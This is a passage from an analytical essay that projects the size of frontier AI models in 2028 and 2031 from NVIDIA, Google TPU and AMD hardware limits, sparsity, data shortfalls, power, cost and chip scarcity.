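If Kyber ships in 2028 and follows Blackwell's timetable, the first very large clusters would start running around the end of that year or in 2029. Developers that depend on NVIDIA would have to serve their 2028 models on Vera Rubin NVL72, with its bound of 83 trillion. A 240-trillion-parameter model would then be far too large, so the projection needs a lower sparsity. The following calculation is our own:

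1. With a budget of 2 × 10^28 FLOP and 120 tokens per active parameter, the formula gives 5.3 trillion active parameters and 630 trillion training tokens.
2. With 200 trillion unique tokens, the developer is short by a factor of 3.2.
3. Splitting the shortfall multiplies the active parameters by 1.8, to 9.4 trillion, and the model passes over the data 1.8 times.
4. At 8x sparsity, the model has about 75 trillion total parameters.

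This is just under the bound of 83 trillion. NVFP4's scaling factors lower the bound by a ninth to 74 trillion, which would put the model right at the limit. At Epoch AI's fitted efficiency, the model would run at about 24 tokens per second, slower than the leading models of 2026.

| Assumptions for a 2028 model at 8x | Budget (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2 × 10^28 | 9.4T | 75T |
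| Repeats the data 3.2 times instead of enlarging the model | 2 × 10^28 | 5.3T | 42T |
| Enlarges the model instead of repeating data | 2 × 10^28 | 16.7T | 133T |
| 20% utilization and 90% goodput | 9 × 10^27 | 5.2T | 41T |
| One gigawatt instead of three | 6 × 10^27 | 3.8T | 30T |

Only one row exceeds the Rubin bound, and it assumes that the developer never repeats data. Few developers would have a reason to avoid repetition, since published experiments on small models found that a second pass over the data is worth nearly as much as fresh text. Most of the uncertainty lowers the estimate, and a range of 30 to 75 trillion parameters is a better forecast for 2028 than any single figure.

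The Kyber delay thus reduces the largest model that NVIDIA hardware can serve in 2028 from 240 trillion parameters to 75 trillion or fewer. The drop in quality is much smaller. In Apple's sparsity experiments, by our reading of the graphs, an 8x model needed about a third of the compute of a dense model to reach the same loss, and a 30x model needed about a sixth. A developer limited to 8x therefore needs at most twice as much compute as one using 30x. The gap is smaller when data is short, because sparser models need more data.

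### Why parameter counts will overstate progress

Under the original road map, total parameters would grow 22-fold between 2026 and 2028. With plentiful data and constant sparsity, a model 22 times larger would need about 500 times the compute, but the projected compute budget grows only 15-fold. The rest of the growth in size comes from higher sparsity and from enlarging the model to make up for missing data. A headline such as "240 trillion parameters" would therefore make progress look much faster than it was.

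A better measure is effective compute, the budget that would reach the same loss if the developer had unlimited new data and chose the best model size. Suppose loss falls equally fast with parameters and with tokens, with exponents around 0.3. Making the model 1.8 times too large and training it on 1.8 times too few tokens, as in the 2028 calculation, then wastes about 10 percent of the budget. Repeated tokens also reduce loss slightly less than new ones. A 15-fold increase in the budget therefore increases effective compute by perhaps 10 to 14 times.

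The waste grows in later years. By 2031, the shortfall reaches a factor of 15 at 30x sparsity, and about 40 percent of the budget is wasted before any penalty for repeating the data four times.

| Period | Budget growth | Budget growth per year | Effective growth, before any repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2026 | 6.5x | 2.5x | 6.5x |
| 2026 to 2028, 8x sparsity throughout | 15x | 3.9x | 14x |
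| 2028 to 2031, 30x sparsity throughout | 11x | 2.2x | 8x |

Pretraining would therefore speed up until 2028 and then slow to about twofold a year. If scale brings large gains, most of them should come by 2028, because after that developers can no longer increase the power for a single run as quickly.

These factors are hard to convert into capability. A run with a tenth to a fourteenth of the 2026 budget would use about 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than the largest runs of early 2024. Some analysts suspect that OpenAI's GPT-4o was pretrained around then and that later models, up to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, reused its pretraining. If so, the step from 2026 to 2028 would be about as large as the one from GPT-5.1 to the flagship models of 2026. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be somewhat smaller and take three years instead of two.

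The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not published the size of any of those runs, and much of the difference between the models came from RL and better methods. A new method could make this calculation obsolete, and a developer that uses AI for its own research may find such methods sooner.

### Power, money and a shortage of chips

A 2028 training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP needs about 1.3 million Blackwell GPUs for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. At Abilene's power per GPU, that is about 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, three times as much as the largest site had running in late 2026. At measured MoE speeds, the same run needs 2.9 million GPUs and about 6 gigawatts. OpenAI's next large Texas site will not be complete until late 2028, so the company may have to split such a run across several sites or make it smaller.

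Money looks less restrictive. At the ownership cost of $1.86 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026, the run would cost $5 billion to $12 billion. That is 7 to 15 times the cost of the 2026 run, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Rubin only partly eases the power limit. A Rubin rack probably draws about 225 kilowatts, 1.6 times as much as a GB300 rack, so twice the training speed per GPU means only about 1.3 times the training per watt. SemiAnalysis estimated a similar gain in serving, with a gigawatt of Rubin racks bringing in 39 percent more revenue and 42 percent more profit than the best GB300 configuration, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. At 170 tokens per second per user, Rubin delivers up to 67 times the throughput for the same cost, mostly because GB300 can barely reach that speed.

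Serving customers also competes with training for chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the supply of AI output with demand. It calculated that if the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 all ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion output tokens per second with short prompts, or 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

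Demand is harder to measure. Google's token counts and one estimate for the whole industry had both grown about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI extrapolated from the token use of engineers at Apple and Meta to all software engineers who use AI daily, and estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The fleet could meet all of that demand if prompts were short but might not if they were long. If demand and supply keep growing at their current rates, the ratio of demand to supply will nearly triple every year.

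Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near and that the price of tokens from large models would rise. It expected everyday users to move to smaller models, which improve quickly, and companies to pay for the largest ones where the work justified it. A weakness of the estimate, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models behind today's token counts are.

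The evidence since then is mixed. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) quotes figures Kress gave investors in November. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its introduction. Rising rents on old chips are strong evidence of scarcity. But token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May, while Epoch AI had expected them to rise for large models. Kress's figure covers all tokens, so the drop could reflect a shift to smaller models, better software, or both.

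NVIDIA does not expect the shortage to end soon. Tom's Hardware reports that demand still exceeds supply and that the company has committed $390 billion to suppliers, with multi-year memory contracts accounting for most of the latest increase. It also plans new prices for its next fiscal year to offset higher costs. Memory is the scarce component most closely tied to model size. Li (2026) warns in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, a report in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, that smaller memories could force developers to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

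Scarcity probably affects the size of the most widely used model more than that of the largest one. A lab can train a 30-trillion-parameter model in 2027, use it internally and sell it at a high price, while most customers use something several times smaller. Anyone estimating the size of the largest models from popular products would then guess too low.

### What TPUs and AMD's racks change

Developers with access to Google's TPUs do not depend on Kyber. A block of 512 Ironwood chips has about 98 terabytes of HBM on one network and can read all of it in about 27 milliseconds. By the serving formula, the block can run 98 trillion parameters at half a byte each, slightly more than four Rubin racks can. The 2,048-chip groups that Google offered in late 2025 could in principle run the 240-trillion-parameter model.

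The formula ignores traffic between chips, where the TPU network is weakest. When expert traffic is spread evenly, each chip in the 512-chip block can send only about 100 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,500 in a Rubin rack. A very sparse model with narrow experts could therefore run slowly on the TPUs.

AMD's Helios rack, launched in July 2026, is another option, with 432 gigabytes of HBM per GPU and about 31 terabytes in total. At the bandwidth TechRadar gives, three racks just meet the time limit and can run 93 trillion parameters. These are AMD's own specifications, and independent benchmarks may show lower figures.

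SemiAnalysis thinks the Kyber delay gives Google and AMD a rare opening against NVIDIA. The delay should matter less to the labs than the gap in memory suggests. In 2027 a Rubin rack can hold any model that the projected budgets justify, so Google and Anthropic would gain little from larger domains. In 2028 they could choose 30x sparsity while a developer with only NVIDIA racks stayed near 8x. That advantage is worth at most a factor of 2 in compute, or about six months of growth at the projected pace. OpenAI could reduce this advantage by renting TPUs, which Google sells to outside customers, or by spreading a model's experts over several racks and accepting the slower network.
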